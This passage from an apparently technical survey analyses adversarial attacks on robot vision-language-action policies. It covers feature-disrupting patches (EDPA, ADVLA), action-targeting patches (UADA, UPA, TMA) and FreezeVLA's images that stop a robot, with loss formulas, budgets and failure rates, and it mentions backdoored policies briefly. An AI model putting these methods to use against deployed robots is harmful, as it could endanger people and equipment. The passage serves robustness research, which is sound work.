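A software error may have inflated some of the losses. *La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published LIBERO-Plus evaluation code adds stray text, such as "light 1", to the instructions of 8,493 of the 10,030 variants, so the policy faces a damaged instruction as well as a changed scene. Correcting the text raised the overall score of Fast-WAM, a policy built on a video generator, by 19.3 points. Policies built on vision-language models gained at most 1.4 points in these tests, so the error probably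 explains little of the largest losses in the table.

### Does training on noise help against attacks?

Training on varied images clearly helps against natural noise. When Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on their additional trajectories, its success under sensor noise rose from 78.6% to 89.3%. Clémente and colleagues tested several ways of training a small policy of their own and measured its success on the same category:

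| Training | Success under sensor noise, % |
|---|---|
| wrist camera sometimes left out | 42.0 |
| either camera sometimes left out | 67.1 |
| either camera left out, visual encoder fine-tuned | 73.3 |
| either camera left out, images randomly altered | 81.4 |
| all three | 83.6 |

The policies in the last three rows trained for longer than those in the first two, so the method accounts for only part of their gains. The first two policies trained for the same time, but the second did 25 points better without any altered images. Part of a policy's resistance to noise may come from not depending too much on one camera.

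Training on noise can also leave performance on clean images nearly unchanged. After training on demonstrations with random-sign noise at 8/255, SmolVLA succeeded in 73.8% of clean rollouts, compared with 74.2% after normal training.

Training on random noise protects a model less against an attacker than against noise. Ford and colleagues found that training image classifiers on Gaussian noise made them somewhat more resistant to small adversarial perturbations, and that training on adversarial examples also reduced their errors in noise. The benefit may be limited because the distance to the nearest error grows slowly as the error rate in noise falls. By their formula, if the boundary is flat, cutting the error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 from 1% to 0.01% increases that distance only from 0.23 to 0.37. Even an error rate of one in a million gives a distance of just 0.48, whereas a perturbation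 that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of about 12.

π0 kept a success rate of 79.4% under sensor noise in LIBERO-Plus, and π0.5 reached 87.1% in the IndustrialVLA-Bench runs, but Tae and Lee's optimised patches made each policy fail almost every task it could normally solve. The two kinds of test changed the images in different ways, so they do not measure how much protection training with noise provides. Measuring that would require training the same policy with and without noise, then computing a new perturbation against each version's weights.

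## Attacks on the features produced by the visual encoder

An attacker can aim directly at the vectors, or features, that the vision stage passes to the policy's backbone. If E is the vision stage, o the clean image and δ the perturbation, the attacker maximises

the distance between E(o + δ) and E(o).

The attacker needs only images and the weights of the vision stage, not actions or demonstrations. Each gradient step takes little compute because it skips the backbone, which may have billions of parameters. The same loss works whether the policy outputs tokens, numbers or flow-matching steps. *TAPDreamer* (2026) gives this independence from the action format as the reason for attacking a public encoder that several policies share.

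The distance between the clean and perturbed features is at its minimum of zero on the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero. An attack that changes every pixel slightly therefore has to start by adding random noise to the image. A larger drawback is that the attacker does not choose what the robot does. The attacker tries to make the task fail by badly distorting the features, assuming that the policy will then output wrong actions.

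### The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack

The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), by Xu and colleagues, computes one patch from two losses. Both use the vectors that the vision stage outputs for the small tiles into which it divides the image. Let pᵢ be the vector for tile i in the clean image and p′ᵢ the vector for the same tile once the image contains the patch. The contrastive loss is

−(1/N) × Σᵢ log [exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ⱼ)/τ)],

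where N is the number of tiles, cos is the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) and τ is a constant that sets how much small differences count. The fraction is close to 1 if a clean tile resembles its own patched version more than any other tile. Maximising the loss breaks this match, so the features no longer show reliably what is where.

In an image with only two tiles and τ = 0.07, a clean tile might have a similarity of 0.9 to its own patched version and 0.6 to the other tile. The fraction is then 0.986 and the loss is 0.014. If the attack swaps the two similarities, the loss rises to 4.3. But if it lowers both by 0.4, to 0.5 and 0.2, the loss stays at 0.014, although the features have changed a great deal. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out this problem and adds a second term that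 directly lowers each tile's similarity to its clean version.

The alignment loss brings in the instruction. With wⱼ for the vector of word piece j and M for the number of word pieces, it is

(1/(N × M)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ)|.

It measures how much the patch raises or lowers the similarity between each tile and each part of the instruction. For example, the patch may make a tile that shows a bowl less similar to "bowl", or make a tile that shows an empty part of the table more similar to it.

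EDPA maximises 0.8 times the contrastive loss plus 0.2 times the alignment loss, after dividing each by a running average to make their sizes comparable. The paper's text swaps the names of the two losses. The formula labelled "alignment" contains no words from the instruction, so it is clearly the contrastive loss.

The balance between the contrastive and alignment losses hardly matters on OpenVLA, where patches work at every weighting from 0 to 1. On π0, task failures increase with the weight on the contrastive loss. Pang and colleagues suggest that the alignment loss may contribute little because a general vision-language model's image and instruction vectors are poorly aligned on robot images even before an attack.

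In the main tests, the patch measured 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, and Xu and colleagues optimised it for up to 50,000 steps. They used separate patches for the outside and wrist cameras on policies that have both. The failure rates, in per cent, are averages over three seeds:

| Policy | Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | none | 14.1 | 12.0 | 26.9 | 48.1 | 25.3 |
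| OpenVLA | random | 34.8 | 39.2 | 37.9 | 74.9 | 46.7 |
| OpenVLA | EDPA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | none | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | random | 8.1 | 15.9 | 5.1 | 28.1 | 14.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | EDPA | 39.7 | 52.3 | 80.8 | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| π0 | none | 3.5 | 2.3 | 12.0 | 40.8 | 14.7 |
| π0 | random | 4.0 | 4.3 | 17.5 | 51.9 | 19.4 |
| π0 | EDPA | 29.8 | 39.5 | 44.3 | 70.7 | 46.1 |

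EDPA is as effective against OpenVLA as attacks that use the whole model. In the same tests, the two untargeted attacks that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, which maximise errors in the actions, each made 97.4% of rollouts fail. OpenVLA is too easy a target to show which attack is strongest, since all three failure rates are so close to 100%.

The random patch did far more harm to OpenVLA here than in the 2024 study. Placement may explain this, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes cover important objects, and Wang and colleagues avoided covering them. Some of EDPA's effect on OpenVLA could therefore come from blocking the view of these objects. The gaps of 50 and 27 points between EDPA and the random patch on OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are better measures of what the optimisation adds.

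Xu and colleagues noticed that the finished patches look somewhat like robot arms, and they suspect that the encoder has overfitted to the arm, which appears in every outside view of the training data. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) found that one of the 2024 attacks, which optimises its patch on actions, also creates strong robot-like features at the patch's location. If the policy treats the patch as part of the arm, it may plan its movements from the wrong starting point. Attention maps for OpenVLA are consistent with such a distraction. With a random patch, attention from the instruction's words still goes mostly to the arm and the relevant objects, but with an EDPA patch it goes mostly to the patch.

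### ADVLA: small changes in a few regions

*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) also attacks the vision stage, but with changes that are hard to see, altering each colour value by at most 4/255. For every frame, the attack records the clean features after the projector, adds faint noise to the image, and takes six PGD steps of 1/255 to maximise 1 − cos(F, F_clean), where F denotes the perturbed features.

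ADVLA uses attention inside the visual encoder to target its changes to the image. The encoder assigns a weight to each of 256 tiles, and the weights are usually highest on the robot arm. One version of ADVLA multiplies the gradient by these weights. A second optimises changes only in the 10% of tiles with the highest weights, about 25 of them, although the algorithm as written leaves faint starting noise on the rest of the image. A third may change every tile but computes the loss only on the most heavily weighted ones.

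The experiments covered only OpenVLA. These are its average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites, in per cent, compared with 23.5% on clean images:

| Limit per colour value | Steps | Random noise | All tiles | Top 10% of tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | 24.3 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 25.2 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| 4/255 | 6 | 25.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 23.9 | 100 | 100 |

Noise within the same limits is almost harmless, even at 8/255. Restricting the changes to a tenth of the tiles does not weaken the attack. The effect of the budget is less clear, because the weakest attack also had the fewest steps. At 4/255, going from four steps to six raised the failure rate from 91% to 100%, so an attack at 2/255 might also do better with more steps.

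One step of the attack takes about 0.06 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, and each image takes 0.36 seconds. Zhang and colleagues compare this with about 15 hours to make one of the 2024 patches. A finished patch needs no more computation, while ADVLA has to start again at every frame, so the two have used the same amount of time after about 150,000 frames. OpenVLA runs at six control steps a second, so ADVLA would have to be about twice as fast to attack a moving robot.

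### VLA-Fool: patches, noise and mismatched instructions

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents VLA-Fool, a collection of attacks on OpenVLA's images, instructions, or both. Its patch attack maximises the squared distance between the clean and attacked actions, so it is not a feature attack. A patch attached to the robot's arm made every rollout fail. A patch that imitated a small object in the scene caused failure in 64.0% of rollouts on Spatial, 66.8% on Object, 77.8% on Goal and 94.6% on Long.

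The noise attacks use no gradients. The average failure rate was 48.5% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 (on the 0–255 pixel scale) and 84.9% under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Both are much stronger than noise limited to 8/255.

The cross-modal attack works on features and resembles EDPA's alignment loss, with one important difference. It perturbs the image and the instruction together and maximises

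(1/(N × M)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, w′ⱼ)|,

where w′ⱼ is the vector for the altered instruction. Failure rates were between 90% and 100%. Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking the link between image and language features is "sufficient and necessary" to make actions fail.

The experiment establishes neither half of that claim. The instruction changed along with the image, and a different instruction may make a robot fail the original task even if its image features are intact. Yan and colleagues also did not check that no failure occurs without the broken link, which they would need to do to show that it is necessary. The results also have no row for unattacked rollouts, and the limit of 200 control steps may have been too short for some of the long tasks.

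The samples are also small. Yan and colleagues ran five trials per task, which would give 50 rollouts for a suite of ten tasks. With 50 rollouts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and even 50 failures out of 50 would be consistent with a true failure rate of 93%. Some of the published percentages, such as 92.86%, cannot come from 50 rollouts, though 39 of 42 would give that figure.

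### When changed features leave the action alone

The policy receives the image only through its features, so an image attack must change the features to change the action. However, features can change without affecting the action. Suppose a policy computes a movement as 2z₁ + 0z₂ from two feature values. Changing z₁ by 1 shifts the movement by 2, while changing z₂ by 5 has no effect. An attacker who maximises the distance between the original and attacked features would choose the change to z₂ because it is larger.

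Real policies leave much more room for this. OpenVLA's vision stage outputs 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers, about a million values, and the policy turns them into seven action components. Under a linear approximation, which holds for small changes, a change to these values has no effect on the action if it is at right angles to the gradients of all seven components. The approximation fails for large changes, which can also produce features unlike any in the training data, and the policy may respond badly to these. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well feature attacks work.

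Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PASA-KV*, tested the question inside FastWAM, a robot policy built on a video model. The part of the network that generates actions reads the image through attention. It compares a query with a key from each tile to decide how much weight the tile gets, then adds up the tiles' values using those weights. To first order, the content it reads changes by

(1/√d) × Σⱼ aⱼ(q · δkⱼ)(vⱼ − y) + Σⱼ aⱼδvⱼ,

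where aⱼ is the weight on tile j, q is the query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the tile's key and value, y is the content before the attack, and d is the length of the query. A change to a key has no effect if it is at right angles to the query, and a change to a value has little effect if the tile gets little weight.

They optimised a separate patch against each of 30 layers to move that layer's keys and values as far as possible. Across layers, the strength of the attack correlated at only 0.32 with how far the keys moved and 0.53 with how far the values moved. They then trained stronger patches against selected layers. The robot still succeeded in 47.5% of rollouts when they picked the layers with the largest displacement, but in only 1.5% when they picked layers by how much a short trial attack changed what the action generator read. Evenly spaced or random choices gave success rates of 18.5% to 86.5%,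 so picking by displacement was no better than some arbitrary choices.

The final patches in this comparison all maximised displacement, including those that reduced the success rate to 1.5%. A feature objective can therefore be very effective if it targets features that the action depends on. But finding those features required access to the backbone, which an attacker with only the encoder does not have.

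There is also evidence that encoder attacks can cause action errors that are much more harmful than random errors of the same size, even though these attacks don't compute the policy's actions. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Long with an EDPA patch, removed the patch after five action chunks (two seconds), and let the policy continue. It completed 36.2% of the tasks. When they instead added random errors of the same size to the actions, it completed 89.9%. Keeping the random errors in one direction throughout the two seconds made little difference (87.0%).

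Pang and colleagues' tests on OpenVLA suggest the same. They optimised a patch on the vision-language model that OpenVLA was built from. On LIBERO-Spatial, this patch moved the actions only about 12% further than a random patch did, but the success rate was 39.0% with it and 66.2% with the random patch.

### Conflicting results on π0 and π0.5

Tae and Lee found EDPA ineffective on π0 with a 32-pixel patch, so they reported it with a 64-pixel one. On π0.5, even the larger patch moved the actions less than random pixels did, with a NAD of 2.1% compared with 2.7%. Other tests of EDPA had more success. Converted to relative ASR, in per cent, the results are:

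| Test | π0, EDPA | π0, random | π0.5, EDPA | π0.5, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 36.8 | 5.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Tae and Lee | 25.3 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| *RefCloth* | 45.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 | 8.0 |

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the last row in *RefCloth*, which mainly studies a patterned tablecloth as an attack. They probably computed the EDPA patches on OpenVLA-OFT, as they did the cloth's pattern, which would make the 27.4% on π0.5, a different model, more striking.

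Tae and Lee's version of EDPA had several disadvantages. They optimised the patch for 500 steps instead of up to 50,000, gave the contrastive loss a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8, and put the patch only in the wrist camera's image. The number of cameras attacked can matter a great deal. When Liu and colleagues put their cloth in only the outside view, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Object fell from 98% to 88%. It fell to 75% with the cloth in only the wrist view, and to 34% with the cloth in both views.

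These disadvantages cannot be the whole explanation. Tae and Lee's own attack, which targets the first flow-matching step, made π0.5 fail 99.3% of the tasks it could otherwise solve, using the same number of steps and a patch of the same size in the same place. A highly effective patch was therefore possible in that position, but optimizing EDPA's loss for 500 steps did not produce one. EDPA's patch may have changed the features in ways that the action generator ignores, or it may have barely changed them. Tae and Lee did not report the size of the feature change, so it is unclear which happened.

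An attack that computes the action is not necessarily stronger either. In the same comparison, an attack on the final actions reached 13.2% on π0 with a 32-pixel patch, while EDPA reached 25.3% with the larger patch. The attack on the final actions reached 30.5% on π0.5 with a 64-pixel patch.

A successful feature attack is good evidence that a policy has a weakness, and it requires little model access or computation. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because optimizing a loss tied more closely to the actions may still produce a patch that works. Recording how far the features and the actions moved on the same frames would show whether the attack failed to disturb the encoder or disturbed features that the policy does not use.

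## Attacks on policies that output discrete action tokens

When a policy outputs discrete action tokens, an attacker has more control over how the arm moves than when distorting the policy's visual features. At every step, OpenVLA assigns a probability to each possible value of each action component, and an attacker with the weights can compute how changing the pixels would affect those probabilities. Wang and colleagues (2024) used this calculation to build patches that drive the arm off course or hold one action component at a chosen value. FreezeVLA uses it to find images that stop the robot.

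### Why the next bin is not enough

OpenVLA rescales the range of an action component to run from −1 to 1 before dividing it into bins. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer*, which reproduces OpenVLA's method, 256 evenly spaced edges divide this range into 255 intervals about 0.0078 wide, and each token decodes to the midpoint of its interval. Papers usually describe 256 bins, but the difference has no practical effect. A demonstrated movement of 0.25, for example, becomes a token that decodes to 0.251, and the neighbouring tokens decode to 0.243 and 0.259.

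If the x movements in the training data span 5 cm per step, switching to the next bin changes the movement by 0.2 mm. This hardly matters for a robot arm, whereas any change of label is an error for an image classifier. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026), a study of fine-tuning OpenVLA, uses an accuracy measure that accepts any prediction within five bins of the demonstrated one, which is 2% of the range, or 1 mm in this example.

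Small changes to an action can still matter in two cases. The gripper is either open or closed, so a small change can switch it if it crosses the threshold between the two. An error of one bin in the same direction at every step would also add up to 2 cm over 100 steps if the policy never corrected it. Neither case gives the attacker much control over the arm's path, so Wang and colleagues designed objectives that account for the size and direction of the movement.

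### Lowering the probability of the correct bin

For comparison, they adapted a standard attack on classifiers and called it the Untargeted Manipulation Attack, or UMA. For one action component, the attacker minimises

log p(correct bin),

averaged over recorded frames, where the correct bin is the one that contains the demonstrated action. This is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that OpenVLA's developers minimised in training, so UMA in effect runs the training backwards, on the pixels instead of the weights.

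The loss depends only on the probability of the correct bin, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to the next bin or to one at the opposite end of the range.

### UADA: moving the action as far as possible

The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack, or UADA, pushes each component towards whichever end of its range is farther from the demonstrated action. The policy executes the most probable bin, but this choice gives no useful gradient, because it stays the same under small changes to the image and then jumps. UADA therefore uses a soft action, the average of all bin values weighted by their probabilities:

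soft action = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

The attacker minimises the squared distance between the soft action and the far end of the range, summed over the attacked components.

With five bins, the values vₖ on the paper's scale are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If the demonstrated action is 0.4, the far end is 1.0. The table compares a clean image with three possible results of an attack:

| Image | Probabilities of the five bins, % | Executed value | Soft action | UMA loss | UADA loss |
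|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5, 80, 10, 3, 2 | 0.4 | 0.434 | −0.22 | 0.320 |
| Shifted to the next bin | 5, 10, 80, 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.574 | −2.30 | 0.181 |
| Shifted to the far end | 5, 10, 2, 3, 80 | 1.0 | 0.886 | −2.30 | 0.013 |
| Spread over several bins | 0, 40, 0, 25, 35 | 0.4 | 0.710 | −0.92 | 0.084 |

On the clean image, the soft action is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.80 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.434, and the UADA loss is (0.434 − 1)² = 0.320. The UMA loss is the same for a shift to the next bin and a shift to the far end, but the UADA loss is about 14 times lower for the shift to the far end.

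The last row shows a weakness of the soft action. The UADA loss has dropped by almost three quarters, but the correct bin is still the most probable, so the arm moves exactly as before. Further optimisation would normally fix this, since the loss approaches zero only if nearly all the probability moves to the far end.

An attacker could also treat the far bin as a label and use a loss that raises its probability directly. But that loss would not fall if probability moved from the bin at 0.4 to the bin at 0.8, even though the arm's movement would then be quite wrong. Wang and colleagues chose the soft action because it gives smoother gradients.

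UADA's target is the end of the action range farthest from the demonstrated movement, so it can change abruptly between frames. On a scale from −1 to 1, the target is −1 for a demonstrated movement of 0.01 and +1 for a movement of −0.01. A patch has the same pixels in every frame, so the gradients from frames with opposite targets may partly cancel.

### UPA: turning the movement around

The Untargeted Position-aware Attack, or UPA, treats the three position components as one arrow in space. If r is the demonstrated movement and a the attacked one, the attacker minimises

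α × cos(a, r) + β / ‖a − r‖,

where cos is 1 for movements in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, and ‖a − r‖ is the distance between them. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.8 and β to 0.2.

If the demonstrated movement is (0.3, 0, −0.4), reversing it gives a loss of −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. Reversing it at a tenth of the speed gives −0.44, and a movement of the same length at right angles gives 0.28. The loss therefore depends much more on direction than on speed, whereas UADA pushes each component towards its limit.

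### TMA: choosing a value

The Targeted Manipulation Attack, or TMA, makes the policy output a value that the attacker has picked. It minimises the cross-entropy

−log p(target bin)

for one or more components. In the main tests, the target was always 0. For a position component, this means that the arm should not move along that axis. For a rotation, it should not turn about that axis.

The failure rate does not show whether TMA reached its target, because a robot that moves wrongly in some other way also fails. The average distance between the predicted and target values is a better measure, and Wang and colleagues also report it for some tests. As they enlarged the patch from 3% to 10% of the image, this distance shrank and failures increased.

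### Two sources for the patches, four suites for the tests

Wang and colleagues built patches from two sources. For the simulated source, they used recordings from LIBERO-Long and the OpenVLA variant fine-tuned on that suite. For the real one, they used BridgeData V2, which has about 60,000 trajectories from 24 environments, and the original OpenVLA. They then tested both kinds of patch in simulation, on four OpenVLA variants, each fine-tuned on one LIBERO suite. A patch built on real data is therefore not a patch tested on a real robot. (They also ran separate trials on a real arm.)

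Each patch covered 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels. To build one, the attacker needs recorded frames with the correct actions. In their 2026 study of partially observable attacks, Wang and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume access to entire trajectories.

The table shows action discrepancy (NAD) and the average failure rate over the four suites, in per cent. The failure rate is 23.5% without an attack and 28.3% with a random patch.

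| Attack | Components | NAD, patch from LIBERO-Long | Failures, patch from LIBERO-Long | NAD, patch from BridgeData | Failures, patch from BridgeData |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMA | x | 14.1 | 99.8 | 26.7 | 73.8 |
| UMA | x, y, z | 11.4 | 99.5 | 23.8 | 78.8 |
| UADA | x | 21.0 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 96.8 |
| UADA | x, y, z | 17.9 | 100 | 27.7 | 100 |
| UPA | x, y, z | 14.5 | 89.7 | 26.9 | 70.7 |

With patches built in simulation, UMA makes 99.8% of rollouts fail when it attacks only the x movement, the same rate as UADA. Making OpenVLA fail in these tests therefore doesn't require an objective designed for robots. UADA only does better in causing larger deviations, with a NAD of 21.0% against 14.1% for UMA.

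UADA's advantage over UMA in failure rate appears with the patches built on real data. UADA makes 96.8% of rollouts fail when it attacks the x movement, 23 points more than UMA, and 100% when it attacks all three position components, 21 points more. The difference is largest on LIBERO-Object, where attacking all three components causes 56.4% of rollouts to fail with UMA and 100% with UADA. Possibly, a patch that moves the action a lot on the frames used to build it can lose some of its effect when the scene and the policy's weights change and still work, while a patch that moves the action only a little may have no effect. The experiment does not test this explanation.

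These gaps are too large to come from chance in the rollouts. They could still depend on the particular patches, because Wang and colleagues report the spread across tasks, not across patches built with different random seeds.

The NAD values for the two sources are not comparable because Wang and colleagues measured each patch's NAD on frames from the dataset they had used to build it. They attribute the higher values on BridgeData to its greater variety. UMA's x patch can therefore have a higher NAD when built from BridgeData but cause fewer failures in LIBERO.

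UPA does worse than UMA with either source, although its NAD is about three points higher. How much worse is uncertain. In the supplement, UPA's failure rate ranges from 86.5% to 93.4% across four settings for α and β. The setting with the highest rate was also used in the main experiment, where the rate was 89.7%, so part of the difference between settings may be variation between runs. Other groups got higher failure rates for UPA on OpenVLA. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of attacks on three policies, reports 94.2%, and Xu and colleagues report 97.4%.

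The attacks also affect the robot's motion differently. UADA pulls the arm far from its normal path. UPA makes the arm move erratically and sometimes leave the camera's view. TMA on the x component shortens the movement along that axis, as intended.

### Holding one component at zero

TMA's failure rates for a target of 0, in per cent, depend on which component the attacker chooses. The suite columns and the first average are for patches built on LIBERO-Long:

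| Component | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | Average, patch from BridgeData |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x movement | 100 | 97.8 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 68.7 |
| y movement | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 84.2 |
| z movement | 100 | 97.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 51.0 |
| rotation about x | 94.0 | 37.4 | 51.2 | 87.6 | 67.6 | 58.6 |
| rotation about y | 100 | 92.6 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 68.8 |
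| rotation about z | 100 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 100 | 93.2 | 51.2 |
| gripper | 99.2 | 86.6 | 67.2 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| x, y and z movement | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86.6 |

Patches from LIBERO-Long are least effective when they target rotation about the x axis. Wang and colleagues explain that many tasks do not need this rotation. The gripper can lift a bowl from above without changing its orientation, so a patch that sets the rotation to 0 does not change what the policy would have done. In their example from LIBERO-Spatial, the robot picks up a bowl and finishes the task despite the patch.

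This may explain why an attack on an unneeded component is weaker, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. On LIBERO-Spatial, the patch aimed at this rotation made 94.0% of rollouts fail, compared with 15.3% without a patch and 28.8% with a random one. If the patch had only set an unneeded rotation to 0, the failure rate would have stayed near 15%. The TMA loss does not constrain the other six components, so the patch probably disturbed those too. Rotations about y and z are also unneeded in the bowl example, yet attacks on them made every Spatial rollout fail.

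An experimenter could separate the two effects with a control run that uses no patch but sets the policy's predicted rotation to 0 at every step. Failures in this run would show the harm from losing the rotation, and any further failures with the patch would come from the patch's side effects.

The patches built on BridgeData raise a similar doubt, because their lowest failure rate, 51.0%, is for vertical movement, which the robot needs to pick anything up. The failure rates may therefore depend more on how well each patch works on a new policy and new scenes than on how much the task needs the component.

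Targets other than 0 were less harmful. With patches from LIBERO-Long aimed at the x movement, Wang and colleagues measured average failure rates of 82.5% and 87.8% for targets of 0.5 and −0.5, and 78.4% and 74.2% for targets of 1 and −1. The predictions were farther from the extreme targets, by 0.132 and 0.107 on average, compared with 0.072 and 0.049 for the moderate ones. An arm that moves sideways at full speed should never reach its object, so the patches may have produced the target value in most frames and left the policy almost undisturbed in the rest.

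### The same attacks on other token-based policies

OpenVLA is unusually easy to attack, so its results may not apply to other policies. Li and colleagues ran the attacks' published code on two more. SpatialVLA also outputs binned actions, but with bins of adaptive size. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs tokens instead of using flow matching. Its tokens encode compressed sequences of actions, so they have no simple order from low to high, and UADA and UPA cannot be applied. The average failure rates, in per cent, are:

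| Policy | UADA | UPA | TMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 100 | 94.2 | 100 |
| SpatialVLA | 39.5 | 43.6 | 54.7 |
| π0-FAST | – | – | 24.8 |

Even these lower figures may overstate the attacks' effect, because they include rollouts that would have failed anyway. Li and colleagues' table of attack results doesn't include failure rates without an attack, but they do report such rates for backdoored versions of the policies, run without the trigger. The backdoored versions of π0-FAST failed in 22% to 25% of rollouts, about as often as π0-FAST did under TMA. The backdoored versions of SpatialVLA failed in 77% to 86% of rollouts on LIBERO-Long, where SpatialVLA failed in 82.8% under UADA. Backdoor training may have made the policies worse, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often the policies fail without an attack. Still, the simulated results are weak evidence that TMA harmed π0-FAST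 at all.

Li and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's vulnerability to its simple action bins. The comparison does not isolate this cause, because the three policies also differ in their visual encoders, backbones and training data. A direct test would train one policy with two different action tokenizers and attack both versions.

### FreezeVLA: an image that stops the robot

FreezeVLA, by a different group also led by a researcher named Wang, aims to make a robot stand still whatever the user asks. It relies on a freeze token, which leads to no movement. For SpatialVLA, which outputs action chunks, this is the end-of-sequence token. If the policy outputs this token first, the robot has no actions to execute. For OpenVLA, the freeze token is a "do nothing" token.

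Let x′ be the perturbed image and c₁ to c₂₀ the instructions that stand in for the user's unknown one. The loss is

L = −[log P(freeze | x′, c₁) + … + log P(freeze | x′, c₂₀)],

which falls as the freeze token becomes more probable. The attack searches for the image that minimises L while changing the instructions to increase it:

1. The attacker collects 20 instructions, either at random from other datasets or by giving the image to o3, a language model from OpenAI, and asking for plausible tasks.
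2. For each instruction, the attacker uses gradients to find the word with the most influence on the loss and tries a synonym from the dictionary WordNet. The synonym stays if it does not make the freeze token more probable. This inner search runs for ten rounds.
3. The attacker takes one PGD step against the resulting instructions, x′ ← Π[x′ − α × sign(gradient of L)], within the budget of 4/255.
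4. The attacker repeats the word search and the image update 100 times.

The paper describes the attack as minimising a loss, but its update formula adds the gradient, which would increase that loss. With L defined as above, the image update has to subtract the gradient.

Suppose the current image produces the freeze token with probability 0.9 for one instruction and 0.2 for another. The loss is 0.11 + 1.61 = 1.72. If the word search finds a synonym that reduces the 0.9 to 0.5, the loss rises to 2.30, and the next image update must also account for the reworded instruction. The full procedure tries up to 20,000 substitutions per image.

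The average success rates over the four LIBERO suites, in per cent, show how much each part contributes:

| Attack | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one instruction | 20.1 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 random instructions | 49.0 | 92.0 | 25.4 |
| 20 instructions from o3 | 70.1 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
| FreezeVLA, random instructions | 65.1 | 93.2 | 54.2 |
| FreezeVLA, instructions from o3 | 73.3 | 95.4 | 59.8 |

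Most of the gain over PGD with one instruction comes from using 20 instructions. When the instructions come from o3, the word search adds only 3.2 points on SpatialVLA and 2.0 on OpenVLA, but 10.7 on π0. It helps more when the initial instructions are random, adding 16 points on SpatialVLA and 29 on π0. On SpatialVLA, most of the benefit of extra instructions comes from the first ten or so.

The attack can exceed these figures. With a budget of 8/255 or more, it froze SpatialVLA in over 95% of cases on average. Increasing the number of image updates beyond 100 also helped, with the largest gains up to about 200 updates.

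### Frozen images and frozen robots

All these rates are per image, not per rollout. In a simulator where only the arm moves, the share of frozen rollouts could be close to the share of frozen images. Once the arm freezes, the next image is almost identical, and a policy that always chooses its most probable token would respond the same way.

In a real scene, camera noise, changing light or a person's hand alters the next image, and each change gives the policy another chance to move. If OpenVLA had an independent 95.4% chance of freezing at each query, it would stay still through 20 queries only 39% of the time. The true figure probably lies between these extremes, and measuring it would require complete rollouts in which other things in the scene can move.

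*AttackVLA* probably doesn't provide this evidence, although it counts an attack as successful only if the robot stays still throughout a trial. Its 24 suite-level results for FreezeVLA and single-instruction PGD match those in the FreezeVLA paper to a tenth of a point, which would be very unlikely in a new experiment. The two papers also share two authors, so Li and colleagues probably reused the per-image results.

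*AttackVLA* lists the third policy's results under π0-FAST, while the FreezeVLA paper calls the policy π0 and describes its actions as continuous. The policy was probably π0-FAST, because the attack needs an end-of-sequence token, which π0-FAST has and the flow-matching version of π0 does not use for its actions. The 59.8% is therefore not evidence that FreezeVLA can stop a flow-matching policy.

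## Attacks on policies that generate actions by flow matching

A flow-matching policy turns random noise into an action chunk in several small steps. It has no token probabilities to shift, but an attacker with the weights can target the finished actions, one of the steps, or all of the steps. This choice can determine whether an adversarial patch does little harm or makes nearly every task fail.

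### From noise to an action chunk

To train π0, Black and colleagues mixed each recorded action chunk A with random noise z of the same shape:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)z.

The flow time τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk) and has nothing to do with time on the robot. As τ grows, the mixture moves in a straight line from z to A with velocity A − z. The network v receives the mixture, τ and the observation o, which consists of the images, the instruction and the joint angles. Training minimises the average of

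‖v(A_τ, o, τ) − (A − z)‖².

The paper gives the target velocity as z − A, but its update rule requires A − z. The released code counts flow time from 1 down to 0, as *One Trajectory, Two Requirements* (Rautela, 2026) describes, and this may explain the sign difference.

To act, the policy draws fresh noise as A₀ and takes ten steps of 0.1, called Euler steps:

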